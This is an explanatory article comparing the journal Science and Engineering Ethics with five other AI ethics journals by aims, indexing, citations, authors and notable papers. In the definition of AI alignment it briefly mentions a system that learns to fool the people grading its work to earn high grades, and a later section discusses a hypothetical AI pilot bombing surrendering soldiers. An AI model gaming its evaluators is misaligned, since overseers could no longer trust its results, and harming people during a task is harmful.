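# Science and Engineering Ethics compared with other AI ethics journals

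## What the journal is for, and how its scope differs from five others

Science and Engineering Ethics is a peer-reviewed journal about moral questions in scientific research, engineering and technology. Opragen Publications founded it in 1995 to cover research ethics and engineering ethics, and Springer now publishes it. It now also regularly publishes papers on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Five other Springer journals compete for the same papers: Minds and Machines, Ethics and Information Technology, AI & Society, Philosophy & Technology, and AI and Ethics. How the journal compares with them depends on whether the comparison is of purpose, citations, authors or coverage of AI alignment.

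Research ethics covers honesty with data, credit for authorship, data sharing, and the treatment of human and animal subjects. Engineering ethics covers the duties of engineers, the ethics of what they design, and how universities teach ethics to engineering students. A standard problem in the field is what an engineer should do when she suspects a fault in a product that her employer wants to ship anyway.

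AI ethics is the study of moral questions raised by building and using AI systems, such as bias, privacy and responsibility for harm. It does not belong to a single discipline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, it requires ethical theory, an understanding of the technologies, and expertise in many areas of social impact. This helps to explain why six journals with quite different histories now publish similar work.

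AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people intend or value. A hiring program that marks down women's applications raises a question of AI ethics, whereas a system that learns to fool the people grading its work, because this earns high grades, has an alignment problem. The two fields overlap on some questions, such as whose values a system ought to pursue, but none of the six journals' statements of aims contains the word "alignment".

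### Aims, editors and access

The *Aims and scope* of Science and Engineering Ethics covers professional education, research and practice, and the effects of innovations and research findings on society. The areas of interest include research ethics, human and animal subjects, computer ethics, energy ethics, biomedical ethics, ethics in design, and ethics education. Artificial intelligence is not listed, so an AI paper has to fit under a broader heading such as computer ethics or "new and emerging technologies".

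AI is more prominent in the journal's editorial structure than in its aims. Behnam Taebi of Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), in the Netherlands, is editor-in-chief, a post he shared with Dena Plemmons of the University of California, Riverside, until she stepped down in 2025. Science and Engineering Ethics also has an area editor for the ethics of AI, which suggests that it receives AI papers regularly. The area editor, Sven Nyholm, holds a chair in the ethics of AI, according to LMU Munich's *Prof. Dr. Sven Nyholm*. He oversees the screening of AI submissions, gives guidance on proposals for themed collections, and advises Taebi on the associate editors who work in the area.

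Since January 2024 the journal has been fully open access, so anyone can read its new articles for free. Authors keep the copyright and publish under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that lets others reuse the work with credit. According to the journal's explanation of the change, the author's institution or funder pays the publication fee, and authors without funds can apply for a discount or waiver. Articles published by subscription before 2024 remain behind a paywall.

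The other five journals are hybrids, meaning that libraries subscribe and an author can pay to make a single article free to read. MPDL's *Minds and Machines*, a catalogue entry from the Max Planck Digital Library, lists that journal as hybrid. Sistema Bibliotecario di Ateneo's *Ethics and Information Technology* and *Philosophy & Technology*, both from the University of Pisa's library, list those two journals the same way. *Open access agreement for xxx* (2026), a January 2026 list of Springer Nature titles, classifies AI & Society and AI and Ethics as hybrid. The difference matters most to authors without grants, who can publish in a hybrid journal at no charge by leaving the article behind the paywall, but need an institutional agreement or a waiver at Science and Engineering Ethics.

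### The five other journals

AI & Society is the oldest of the six. Paperity's *AI & SOCIETY*, which reproduces the current aims, lists 1986 as the founding year. Springer's description listed 1987 until recently, and the library catalogue Finna dates the first issue to July–September 1987, so 1987 is the safer year for the start of publication. Karamjit S. Gill was its editor in about 2024. Its range is the widest of the group, covering the arts, design and digital media as well as philosophy and policy. Authors must supply "a substantial and explicit argument on the societal dimension of research", whatever their method. Unlike those of the other five journals, its aims also mention existential risks from new technologies. One section, Curmudgeon Corner, takes short opinionated letters. Marcus Foth works on that section with Xin Wei Sha, according to QUT's *Announcement* of his appointment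 as associate editor.

Minds and Machines began in 1991, assuming one volume a year up to Volume 36, which opened in March 2026. It has its roots in the philosophy of mind and of computing, and is formally tied to the Society for Machines and Mentality. Mariarosaria Taddeo was its editor-in-chief in about 2024. Its stated aims have shifted toward ethics and governance. In April 2024, the journal's *Aims and scope* listed ten topics, starting with "Machines and Mentality" and ending with "Ethical Aspects of Artificial Intelligence". A newer version, in *Journal Information* on MyHuiban, a website that tracks calls for papers, omits "Machines and Mentality" and includes digital ethics and the governance of AI as separate topics. In it, the editors still call Minds and Machines a philosophy journal and ask for conceptual analysis. The first three papers of 2026, listed in dblp's *Minds and Machines,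 Volume 36*, fit the newer description: one is a review of the European Union's AI Act, one is about whether generative AI degrades human expression, and one is about judges who work with AI.

Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher at TU Delft, founded Ethics and Information Technology in 1999 and was still its editor-in-chief in 2024. The journal's *Editors* page for April 2024 lists Deborah Johnson and Helen Nissenbaum, two early and influential writers on the ethics of computing, among the co-editors. Its *Aims and scope* describes a dialogue between moral philosophy and information and communication technology. Papers may draw on law, public policy, anthropology or cognitive science, but their purpose is to help answer ethical, social and political questions about the technology. Of the five, this journal comes closest to Science and Engineering Ethics on questions of design and use, but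 it lacks that journal's focus on how scientists conduct their research.

Philosophy & Technology has used that name since March 2011. Its first volume was numbered 24 because it continued an older journal, Knowledge, Technology & Policy, according to the Texas A&M University Libraries record *Philosophy & technology*. The 1988 starting date in some reference works is the predecessor's. Luciano Floridi edits the journal, which aims to understand the "conceptual nature and practical consequences" of technologies and so provide foundations for developing them well. Submissions may come from any tradition or discipline. The stated aims exclude very little, and the editor's taste probably counts for more than the written scope.

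AI and Ethics, launched in 2020, is the newest of these journals. Its promotional text in Explore AI Ethics' *AI and Ethics* calls it the "first international, multi-discipline AI and Ethics journal in the field", which is disputable because AI & Society is much older. John MacIntyre and Larry Medsker are the editors-in-chief. Medsker has chaired the US technology policy committee of the ACM, the main American computing society, according to AIhub's *Larry Medsker*, and the journal also leans towards policy. AI and Ethics' *Aims and scope* includes regulation, self-regulation, legislation and public understanding, and a long list of subject areas from agricultural economics to theology. The editors want policy makers and the public, as well as academics, to write for the journal and read it.

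### How much of the journal concerns research and engineering

Springer can easily rewrite a journal's stated aims, but indexing is harder to change. Science and Engineering Ethics lists Medline among its indexing services. Medline is the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical journals, and it supplies much of PubMed, the search engine that medical researchers rely on. None of the other five journals lists Medline, according to lists from about 2024 for Minds and Machines, Ethics and Information Technology and AI & Society, and more recent ones for Philosophy & Technology and AI and Ethics. The first three list the ACM Digital Library and INSPEC, two services for the computing literature, and Science and Engineering Ethics lists neither. Individual papers from the other journals can still reach PubMed through its full-text archive, but a doctor who searches there for work on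 informed consent or data sharing will routinely come across Science and Engineering Ethics.

The journal's most downloaded article, "The Boeing 737 MAX: Lessons for Engineering Ethics", suggests a focus on engineering. It has been downloaded more than 125,000 times and discusses the airliner model that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019 after automated flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. One popular article is weak evidence about a whole journal, particularly when newspapers around the world had covered the case. Because the case involves automation, it also shows how closely engineering ethics and AI ethics can be related.

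The journal's contents are better evidence of its scope. It published 48 items between June 2024 and May 2025, excluding corrections. The table assigns each item to one group based only on its title. The AI and robots group includes any title that refers to AI, language models, robots or self-driving vehicles, even if it also mentions research or engineers. The research practice group covers integrity, authorship, publishing, data sharing, animal experiments and the decisions of working scientists.

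| Subject, by title | Volume 30 (June to December 2024) | Volume 31 (December 2024 to May 2025) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and robots | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Research practice | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Engineering and its teaching | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Other subjects | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| All items | 35 | 13 | 48 |

A few placements are arguable. One paper is in the AI row only because its title contains "responsibility gaps", the usual name for cases where an AI system causes harm and no person seems fairly answerable for it. A study of how teams of scientists and engineers make ethical decisions could go under engineering instead of research practice. A paper on human brain organoids (small clusters of brain tissue grown in a laboratory) could move from the last group to research practice. None of these changes would alter any total by more than one or two.

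AI is therefore the largest single subject, with 18 of the 48 items, in a journal whose aims do not mention it. Research practice and engineering together also account for 18, including papers on predatory journals in Jordan, authorship rules for citizen science, corruption in infrastructure projects, and a teaching tool modelled on a Rubik's Cube. Most of these seem unlikely to appear in Philosophy & Technology or AI and Ethics. By contrast, all sixteen AI & Society papers shown on Paperity in June 2026 concern AI in some way. Sixteen is a small sample, and Paperity carries only open-access papers, but the difference is too large to be an accident.

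The difference between the two volumes is more surprising. In the second half of 2024, the journal published 11 papers on AI and 11 on research practice. Of the first 13 items in volume 31, seven were on AI and one was on research practice. A single themed collection could cause a shift of that size, and 13 items are too few to establish a trend. If the pattern held, though, research ethics would remain mainly in the journal's aims, indexing and back issues.

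The older orientation also shows in the AI papers. At least four of the 18 titles concern the people who build systems or the choices they make. One offers a method for getting AI developers to reflect on bias, and another proposes a list of value-laden terms that need technical specification before a self-driving car can act on them. A third covers care robots and applies value-sensitive design, a way of building ethical considerations into a product from the start. The fourth is about healthcare.

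### A test case: "Embedded Ethics in Practice"

Theresa Willem, Marie-Christine Fritzsche, Alena Buyx and twelve colleagues published "Embedded Ethics in Practice" in December 2024. dblp lists it as article 3 in volume 31 of *Science and Engineering Ethics*. The subtitle describes it as a toolbox for making the study of ethical and social questions part of healthcare AI research. In medical research, the usual safeguard is a committee that approves or refuses a study's plan before work begins. In embedded ethics, ethicists work alongside the developers while they build the system. Suppose a team is training a program to recognise skin cancer and most of its photographs show pale skin. An ethicist in the weekly meeting can raise the problem while there is still time to collect photographs of darker skin. A committee that saw only the original plan might never learn of it.

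The paper's subject places it in AI ethics, but it is also a work of research ethics because it is meant to improve research. That makes it a natural fit for Science and Engineering Ethics. It would have suited AI and Ethics almost as well, because that journal lists bioethics, engineering, and health and medicine among its subject areas, and its aims open with moral questions that arise from basic research and from the design of AI applications.

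AI & Society could plausibly have published the paper by Willem and her colleagues too. It has published a review of ethical approval and informed consent in mental health research that uses AI, which is research ethics. But in about 2024 its rules limited main articles to four authors and "network" articles to ten, with exceptions for special contributions. Willem and her colleagues, fifteen in all, would have needed an exception.

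The philosophical journals are harder to judge. Minds and Machines asks for conceptual analysis, so a toolbox does not fit its stated aims. Yet in 2025 it published "Global Health in the Age of AI", a paper with 25 authors on putting AI into health systems ethically. The contents page in researchr's *Journal* lists among them Amelia Fiske, who also co-wrote "Embedded Ethics in Practice" with fourteen others. So the journal is less strict in practice than its aims suggest. Ethics and Information Technology called for papers on explanatory AI in medicine and healthcare in 2021, so it would have welcomed the subject. But that call was for ethics and epistemology, and a guide for project teams might have needed a more philosophical argument. Philosophy & Technology seems the least likely of the five to have taken the paper, given its interest in conceptual foundations, but its aims would not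 have ruled it out.

On scope alone, at least two other journals could have published the paper much as it stands. But they could not have offered indexing in Medline, which is a considerable advantage for a toolbox meant for healthcare researchers.

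## How often the journals' AI papers are cited

Citation counts give some idea of how many researchers used a paper, and by this measure Science and Engineering Ethics does well. In the largest recent comparison, its AI papers averaged about twice as many citations as AI ethics papers in general in one database and more than twice as many in the other. A small share of the papers received most of those citations, though, and AI & Society leads on measures that increase with the number of papers a journal publishes.

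Nearly all the figures come from two commercial databases, Clarivate's Web of Science and Elsevier's Scopus. Each counts citations only from the publications it selects, so the same paper usually has a different total in each. Neither total includes use in teaching, engineering practice or government, which matters for a journal that wants to influence how engineers work.

### Impact factors

A journal's impact factor for 2024 is the number of citations that its papers of 2022 and 2023 received in 2024, divided by the number of those papers. Idescat's *Citation metrics* also defines a five-year version, which uses the papers of the previous five years. According to *AI Receives an Increased Impact Factor of 5.0* (2025), an announcement by the publisher MDPI about one of its own journals, the numerator includes citations to everything in the journal, while the denominator includes only "citable"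 publications. Clarivate generally leaves letters and editorials out of the denominator, so citations to a letter raise the impact factor even though the letter itself isn't counted. AI & Society has a section for opinionated letters, so it could gain a little from this.

The table gives figures from Springer's pages for Science and Engineering Ethics, AI & Society, Ethics and Information Technology and Minds and Machines.

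| Journal | Impact factor | Five-year impact factor | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Engineering Ethics | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2024 |
| AI & Society | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2023 |
| Ethics and Information Technology | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2022 |
| Minds and Machines | 7.4 | 5.9 | 2022 |

Clarivate released the 2025 figures on 17 June 2026, according to the Polytechnic University of Valencia (UPV, 2026). The *Science and Engineering Ethics* page on Journal Metrics, a journal-comparison website, lists 3.0 and 4.3 as the journal's 2025 figures. Springer gives the same figures for 2024, so "2025" on that page is probably the year of release.

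The table is a poor way to rank the journals because its figures come from different years. Minds and Machines had an impact factor of 7.4 for 2022, but MyHuiban listed 3.4 in December 2025, presumably the 2024 figure. The 2022 figure covered papers from 2020 and 2021, including a very widely cited review of AI ethics guidelines that was too old to count toward the 2024 figure.

Science and Engineering Ethics also publishes few enough papers that a single highly cited one can noticeably raise its impact factor. According to Journal Metrics, it published 107 papers in 2022 and 2023, so an impact factor of 3.0 implies roughly 320 citations to them in 2024. A paper cited 100 times that year would have supplied almost a third of the total. The journal's five-year impact factor is 4.3, so its papers from 2019 to 2021 must have averaged more than 4.3 citations each in 2024, compared with 3.0 for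 the newer papers.

Journal Metrics also calculates its own two-year average for a single, recent year, using the free database OpenAlex. Its *Journal decision profile* of Science and Engineering Ethics lists a score of 4.7. Its profiles of other journals list 9.9 for Ethics and Information Technology, 7.5 for Minds and Machines, and 4.4 for AI & Society. The high score for Ethics and Information Technology may owe a lot to one famous 2024 paper, "ChatGPT is bullshit".

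Scopus publishes a third average, CiteScore, which divides four years of citations by the number of papers from the same four years. The 2024 scores were 11.4 for Philosophy & Technology, 9.8 for AI & Society and 7.8 for Minds and Machines. AI & Society is therefore ahead of Minds and Machines on CiteScore, although it is behind on one of the other two averages. Its CiteScore rose to 10.9 for 2025, according to TU Dresden's *AI & society*.

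These averages include papers on subjects other than AI. That hardly matters for AI & Society, which publishes little outside AI, but it matters a great deal for Science and Engineering Ethics. Journal Metrics lists 249 papers in the journal from 2021 to 2024, and the search described below found at most 76 on AI over a slightly longer period, so AI papers made up less than a third of the total. If they made up a quarter, an impact factor of 3.0 could mean that the AI papers averaged six citations and the others two, or that the AI papers averaged none and the others four.

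### Citations to the AI papers alone

Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society*, come closest to separating out the AI papers. On 9 March 2025 they searched Web of Science and Scopus for English-language articles and reviews published since the start of 2020. Each record had to contain a term for AI or chatbots and a term such as "ethic*", "moral*" or "social impact*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. They found 10,500 papers in Web of Science and 9,860 in Scopus.

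They then compared journals by several measures, including the h-index. A set of papers has an h-index of 12 if 12 of them have at least 12 citations each, but fewer than 13 have at least 13. A journal needs many reasonably successful papers to get a high h-index. How far the best ones exceed the threshold doesn't affect the index, and a journal that publishes more has more chances to raise it.

The last column for each database below divides citations by papers.

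| Journal | Web of Science: papers | Citations | h-index | Citations per paper | Scopus: papers | Citations | h-index | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI & Society | 388 | 3,871 | 31 | 10 | 329 | 4,353 | 34 | 13 |
| Science and Engineering Ethics | 76 | 1,519 | 19 | 20 | 59 | 2,155 | 21 | 37 |
| Ethics and Information Technology | 134 | 986 | 17 | 7 | 93 | 1,138 | 20 | 12 |
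| Minds and Machines | 34 | 1,274 | 12 | 37 | 36 | 1,846 | 13 | 51 |
| Philosophy & Technology | – | – | – | – | 85 | 1,752 | 22 | 21 |

AI & Society has the highest h-index of any journal in both Web of Science and Scopus, and Science and Engineering Ethics comes third in both. The average AI ethics paper had 10.3 citations in Web of Science and 13.9 in Scopus. AI & Society is close to that average for citations per paper, and Science and Engineering Ethics is far above it. Minds and Machines has an even higher average, but very few papers.

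Tararina and colleagues also report an "m-index", which they describe as the h-index divided by the journal's age. AI & Society scores 5.167, which is 31 divided by six. The journal is nearly forty years old, so six must be the number of calendar years the search covered. For these journals, the m-index gives no information beyond the h-index.

The age of the papers is a more serious problem. Papers from 2020 averaged 35.8 citations in Web of Science, while those from 2024 averaged 2.8 because researchers had less time to cite them. About 41% of all the records date from 2024. A journal that expanded its AI coverage that year would have a low average even if its papers were as good as those in other journals. Tararina and colleagues do not break the journals' papers down by year, so some of the difference between AI & Society and Science and Engineering Ethics may be due to the age of their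 papers.

The study also includes papers that have little to do with ethics. Its Web of Science table lists 31 papers from IEEE Transactions on Geoscience and Remote Sensing, which covers satellite and radar data, and gives the journal an h-index of 16, higher than that of Minds and Machines. These papers may have been included because of their acknowledgements. A German-funded laboratory for AI in Earth observation has the word "Ethics" in its full name, and a search of every field in a record would find papers that thank it. The table's 183 papers from BMJ Open, a medical journal, are also doubtful, because the journal's study protocols have the heading "Ethics and dissemination" in their abstracts whatever their subject.

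Tararina and colleagues list a focus on ethics or social effects among their criteria for including a paper. But they analysed 10,500 Web of Science records, the same number that remained after they removed duplicates, so this criterion apparently excluded nothing. This probably affects the figures for the five journals in the table above less than it affects the database averages, because the journals' AI papers are usually about ethics or social effects.

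### A few papers hold most of the citations

Nearly two-thirds of the AI papers in Minds and Machines have no more than a third of the journal's average of 37 citations. The table gives the journal's h-index in Web of Science as 12, so the 22 papers outside the top 12 have at most 12 citations each, or 264 in total. The top 12 therefore account for at least 1,010 of the 1,274 citations, or 79%.

The same calculation gives a much weaker result for Science and Engineering Ethics. Its h-index is 19, so the other 57 papers have at most 19 citations each, or 1,083 in total. The top 19 papers therefore have at least 436 of the 1,519 citations, or 29%.

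The study also reports the g-index, which allows a better estimate. It is the largest number g such that the top g papers have at least g² citations in total. Science and Engineering Ethics has a g-index of 38, so its top 38 AI papers have at least 38² = 1,444 citations. The papers ranked 20th to 38th have at most 19 each, or 361 together, which leaves at least 1,083 for the top 19. Those 19 are a quarter of the journal's AI papers and have at least 71% of the citations. The bottom half have at most 75 in total, about two each.

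So the journal's average is also misleading, though less so than that of *Minds and Machines*. Misleading averages are common in the field. *A Worldwide Bibliometric Analysis of Publications on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Chuang et al., 2022) covers 1,585 papers from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that has since closed. The papers averaged 31 citations each, but 51% had none.

At least 19 of the 76 papers in Science and Engineering Ethics (25%) have 19 or more citations. In Ethics and Information Technology, which has an h-index of 17, at most 17 of 134 papers (13%) can have that many. This difference is better evidence for Science and Engineering Ethics than the raw averages of 20 and 7 citations per paper, because a few famous papers cannot produce it, although a difference in the papers' ages still could.

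### Other searches give other rankings

Qiu, Cheng and Huang (2025), in *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, used a narrower search over a longer period. They searched Web of Science for articles from 2015 to 2025 with both "artificial intelligen*" and "ethic*" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 6,084. Their search could miss papers that use only the abbreviation "AI", which helps to explain why they found fewer papers in each journal than Tararina and colleagues did.

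They also measured co-citation. Two journals are co-cited when another publication cites both. Frequent co-citation suggests that researchers treat a journal as part of the field's common background. A clear limitation is that the measure covers whatever AI ethics authors cite, on any subject and from any year. Nature and Science, which are not ethics journals, rank first and second, with 981 and 819.

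| Journal | AI ethics papers | Co-citation count | Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI & Society | 220 | 684 | 0.05 |
| Ethics and Information Technology | 71 | outside the top ten | – |
| Science and Engineering Ethics | 56 | 533 | 0.16 |
| Minds and Machines | 28 | 571 | 0.27 |

The order by number of papers is the same as in the study by Tararina and colleagues, so it does not seem to depend on the choice of search terms. The two journals with fewer papers again have high co-citation counts for their size. Minds and Machines was co-cited almost as often as AI & Society, with about an eighth as many papers, and Science and Engineering Ethics was just behind. Ethics and Information Technology published more papers than either of them, but its co-citation count must be no higher than the tenth-placed journal's 475.

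Centrality measures how much a journal connects groups of publications that would otherwise be separate. Science and Engineering Ethics scores three times as high as AI & Society, which fits its mix of medical, engineering and philosophical subjects. Qiu and colleagues found a "burst", or sudden rise in citations, for Science and Engineering Ethics from 2019 to 2022, but none for AI & Society. The burst and the gap between the two-year and five-year impact factors of Science and Engineering Ethics suggest that its influence on AI ethics depends heavily on work that is now several years old.

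Only one of these studies puts Science and Engineering Ethics first. *Unveiling Ethical AI* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected 327 papers from Web of Science up to the end of 2023 and ranked journals by how many of those papers each had published. Science and Engineering Ethics had 12. The Journal of Medical Ethics and a data-mining journal tied for second with nine each, and AI & Society was not in the top three.

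The search terms probably explain the result. A paper had to contain a term for AI or a related technique and one of a few exact phrases, including "ethical issues", "medical ethics", "clinical ethics" and "professional ethics". A paper on algorithmic fairness that called its subject "AI ethics" but used none of the exact phrases would not qualify. "Professional ethics" is a standard term in engineering ethics, and it is a keyword of a 2018 paper on robots and bias in Science and Engineering Ethics that Yuan and colleagues list as influential. The medical phrases suit a journal with a long interest in human subjects.

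A lead of three papers would be fragile even with a better search. The methods section also describes the search as covering AI in "oral medicine", which looks like text left over from another project. The ranking is reasonable evidence that the journal publishes on AI in medicine and the professions, but not that it leads AI ethics as a whole.

The choice of search can greatly affect which journals appear to publish the most on AI ethics. When Chuang and colleagues searched papers going back to 1952 for "artificial intelligence" and "ethics", the two journals with the most papers were both robotics journals.

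### The missing journals

AI and Ethics appears in none of these rankings because of where it is indexed. In May 2026, its list of indexing services included neither Web of Science nor Scopus. It also has no impact factor, because Clarivate calculates them only for journals in the main Web of Science collection. BCU Cluj's *Listă titluri Springer Journals 2025* (2025), a Romanian university library's list of Springer titles, leaves the journal's impact factor blank.

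AI & Society would once have had no impact factor either, because it belongs to the Emerging Sources Citation Index. Journals in this part of Web of Science had none until Clarivate extended impact factors to the whole main collection, a change Clarivate (2026) lists among its recent improvements.

The absence of Philosophy & Technology from some rankings is harder to explain. Tararina and colleagues found 85 of its papers in Scopus, and it had the second-highest h-index of any journal in that data. With 85 papers, it would have ranked seventh by number of papers in their Web of Science table, but it isn't listed. It is also missing from Qiu and colleagues' list of the most productive journals, where 24 papers were enough for a place. Both the table and the list relied on Web of Science, so the cause is almost certainly a gap in that database's coverage or in the searches. Its absence from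 the co-citation ranking needs a different explanation, because reference lists include works that Web of Science does not index. The journal may have fallen short of the top ten.

AI and Ethics has many readers despite its missing row. Its papers had 2.1 million downloads in 2025, more than twice the 946,500 for Science and Engineering Ethics. Dimensions and Google Scholar both index AI and Ethics, so a fair count of its citations would have to start with them.

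## Who publishes AI ethics in the journal

No single group dominates the journal's AI papers. Of the 18 that appeared between June 2024 and May 2025, six well-known authors or groups wrote one each, and others wrote the remaining twelve. But these six have written some of the journal's most influential work on AI, and most of them also publish in competing journals.

### The main groups

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, was at Oxford when his group wrote its best-known papers for the journal, and has since moved to Yale. His co-authors include Mariarosaria Taddeo, also of Oxford, Jessica Morley, Huw Roberts, Claudio Novelli and Emmie Hine. They typically review a large literature or a set of policies and reduce it to a short list of principles or recommendations. Roberts led a 2021 paper comparing European and American plans for a "good AI society". In 2024 Hine, Novelli and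 Floridi wrote a commentary, with others, on machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. Floridi wrote for the journal before AI became its largest subject. dblp's *Science and Engineering Ethics, Volume 23* lists a 2017 paper on cloud computing that he wrote with Boudewijn de Bruin.

Philosophers at TU Delft write more about design and responsibility. Ibo van de Poel is the most senior of them. His colleagues Janna van Grunsven and Lavinia Marin wrote the 2024 paper on care robots with Belén Liedo. The paper discusses emotional labour and exploitation in care work. Sven Nyholm, the journal's area editor for AI ethics, has similar interests to this group and worked in Eindhoven and Utrecht before moving to Munich. He argues that people who supervise an AI system can be responsible for the harm it causes, much as a manager can be responsible for an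 employee's mistakes.

Mark Coeckelbergh of the University of Vienna usually writes alone, and his papers are philosophical essays. In a 2020 paper for the journal, he argued that AI systems should be explainable partly because the people they affect are entitled to reasons.

Julian Savulescu and his fellow bioethicists treat AI as one of several technologies that might change human beings. Savulescu co-wrote a 2024 paper on whether a language model trained on a person's own data could help that person become morally better. He also co-wrote papers on brain interfaces and, according to dblp's *Science and Engineering Ethics, Volume 30*, on donating tissue to grow brain organoids. He spent many years at Oxford and now works mainly at the National University of Singapore. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote for a medical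 informatics journal, lists both institutions among its affiliations.

A looser group of authors contributes experiments and applied models. They include Markus Kneer in Graz and Markus Christen in Zurich. Veljko Dubljević, of North Carolina State University, and Dario Cecchini published a 2025 paper on self-driving cars that develops a model in which moral judgements combine assessments of the agent, the deed and the consequences. The journal's first article of 2026, as listed by researchr, is "Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?" by Jürgen Pfeffer, Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl. Utilitarians judge actions by their total effect on well-being. Uhl also co-wrote a 2022 experiment for the journal, which found that people in charge can escape more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than to a person.

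### Two influential papers from 2020

In the three years to 2019, companies, governments and universities produced more than 70 documents on AI ethics principles, but developers had little help in applying them. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) looked for tools that could help. The paper appeared online in December 2019 and in the journal's 2020 volume.

They drew a grid with five principles down the side and seven stages of development along the top. The principles were beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability, which means that people can understand a system and hold someone accountable for it. The stages ran from the business case to monitoring after release. They searched Scopus, PhilPapers, Google and a preprint server, kept the 425 sources that were relevant, practical and not specific to one industry,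 and sorted the tools from those sources into the grid. A developer who wanted to avoid harm could start with a set of privacy principles, later use code that strips out unnecessary data, and finish with a privacy audit.

The tools clustered in a few cells of the table. Developers had the most choice of tools for explaining a model's outputs during testing. Nearly all the tools for beneficence were for the planning stages, and almost no tools of any kind were for deployment. Most tools also required a lot of skill and came with little guidance.

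Morley and colleagues doubted even the popular explanation tools. For example, a lender that rejected a woman's mortgage application because of her sex could truthfully tell her that a much higher income would have changed the decision, without mentioning the real reason.

Some of the sorting is debatable. One of the paper's reviewers thought it somewhat ad hoc, and it isn't obvious why protecting fundamental rights belongs under beneficence rather than justice. But moving a tool to a different principle would not change its stage, so the gap at deployment would remain.

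Most of the same team published a sequel, *Ethics as a Service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021), in *Minds and Machines*. They concluded that almost all the tools were either too flexible or too strict. A flexible tool lets a company pick whichever definition of fairness suits it, while a strict one ignores differences between settings such as a hospital and a school. They wanted developers to keep evaluating a system after its release instead of completing a checklist once.

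The problem persisted after both papers were published. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, a 2024 review, describes many practical approaches but low adoption of ethical guidance. It cites an analysis of more than 160 guidance documents, only ten of which included ways to enforce their guidance. *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare* (2024) similarly criticizes frameworks that specify "what" without "how". Developers can choose from more than 20 measures of fairness, some of which conflict. Science and Engineering Ethics has also published further work on the problem, including Bleher and Braun's *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2023), which compares three approaches.

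The other paper from 2020, *How to Design AI for Social Good*, is about AI projects with a social purpose. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020) collected 27 successful and unsuccessful projects and chose the seven they considered most representative. They proposed seven factors that designers should always consider and should leave out only if they can justify it.

| Factor | What designers should do | Example |
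|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability and incremental deployment | Set requirements that a test could show to have failed, then test in gradually wider settings | Field tests showed that software for planning anti-poaching patrols wrongly assumed flat ground |
| Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors | Prevent people from gaming the inputs, and don't mistake correlations for causes | A teacher could inflate maths grades so that fewer students seem at risk |
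| Receiver-contextualised intervention | Interrupt users no more than necessary, and let them refuse | Software reminds people with cognitive disabilities to take medication, and tries again later if they decline |
| Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes | Explain decisions in terms the audience understands, and disclose the system's goal | Staff at homeless shelters found explanations based on a map of friendships counter-intuitive |
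| Privacy protection and data subject consent | Respect the level of consent that people have given | A hospital hand-washing monitor used depth images that hide people's identities |
| Situational fairness | Remove irrelevant data that could cause bias, but keep what inclusion or safety requires | A virtual teaching assistant congratulated men who were expecting a baby and ignored women |
| Human-friendly semanticisation | Leave people free to decide what things mean | Software that predicts how courts will use the word "violation" should not define it for judges |

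The seven projects illustrate the factors but do not test them. Floridi and colleagues chose the projects partly for their potential to corroborate the factors, so their good fit is unsurprising. The factors can also conflict. To prevent manipulation, designers may have to hide how inputs affect a result, but a good explanation reveals this. Floridi and colleagues leave designers to resolve such conflicts case by case.

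Other philosophers soon adopted the list. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) used the seven factors to adapt value-sensitive design to AI. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* (2021) then applied the combined method to robots that care for elderly people.

### Blame for an AI pilot's war crime

The philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. He argued that neither its programmer nor its commander would deserve blame, because neither controlled the decision, and that blaming a machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer punishment. John Danaher added in Ethics and Information Technology in 2016 that people want to punish someone for serious harm, so if nobody deserves punishment there will be a "retribution gap", and they may blame the wrong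 person. Kraaijeveld replied in Science and Engineering Ethics with *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), which questions whether what people want shows what they ought to do.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested the psychological claim. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and analysed the answers of the 307 who passed their checks on attention, reading time and native language. Everyone read a version of Sparrow's story in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory and its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The study randomly varied whether the pilot was an experienced human or an AI system able to make its own decisions. Participants rated how wrong the act was, and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 to 7.

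The table gives the differences in moral responsibility as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Country | Participants | Human pilot more responsible than AI pilot | General more responsible when the pilot is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
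| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan. They held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human pilot, but less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb. The combined average for pilot and general did not differ significantly between the versions.

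Participants' willingness to hold a machine responsible is the most striking result, because almost no philosopher thinks this is appropriate. Kneer and Christen worry that companies or armies could exploit it to avoid blame. They also write that people partly excuse commanders who work with AI, but participants in their study rated the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI.

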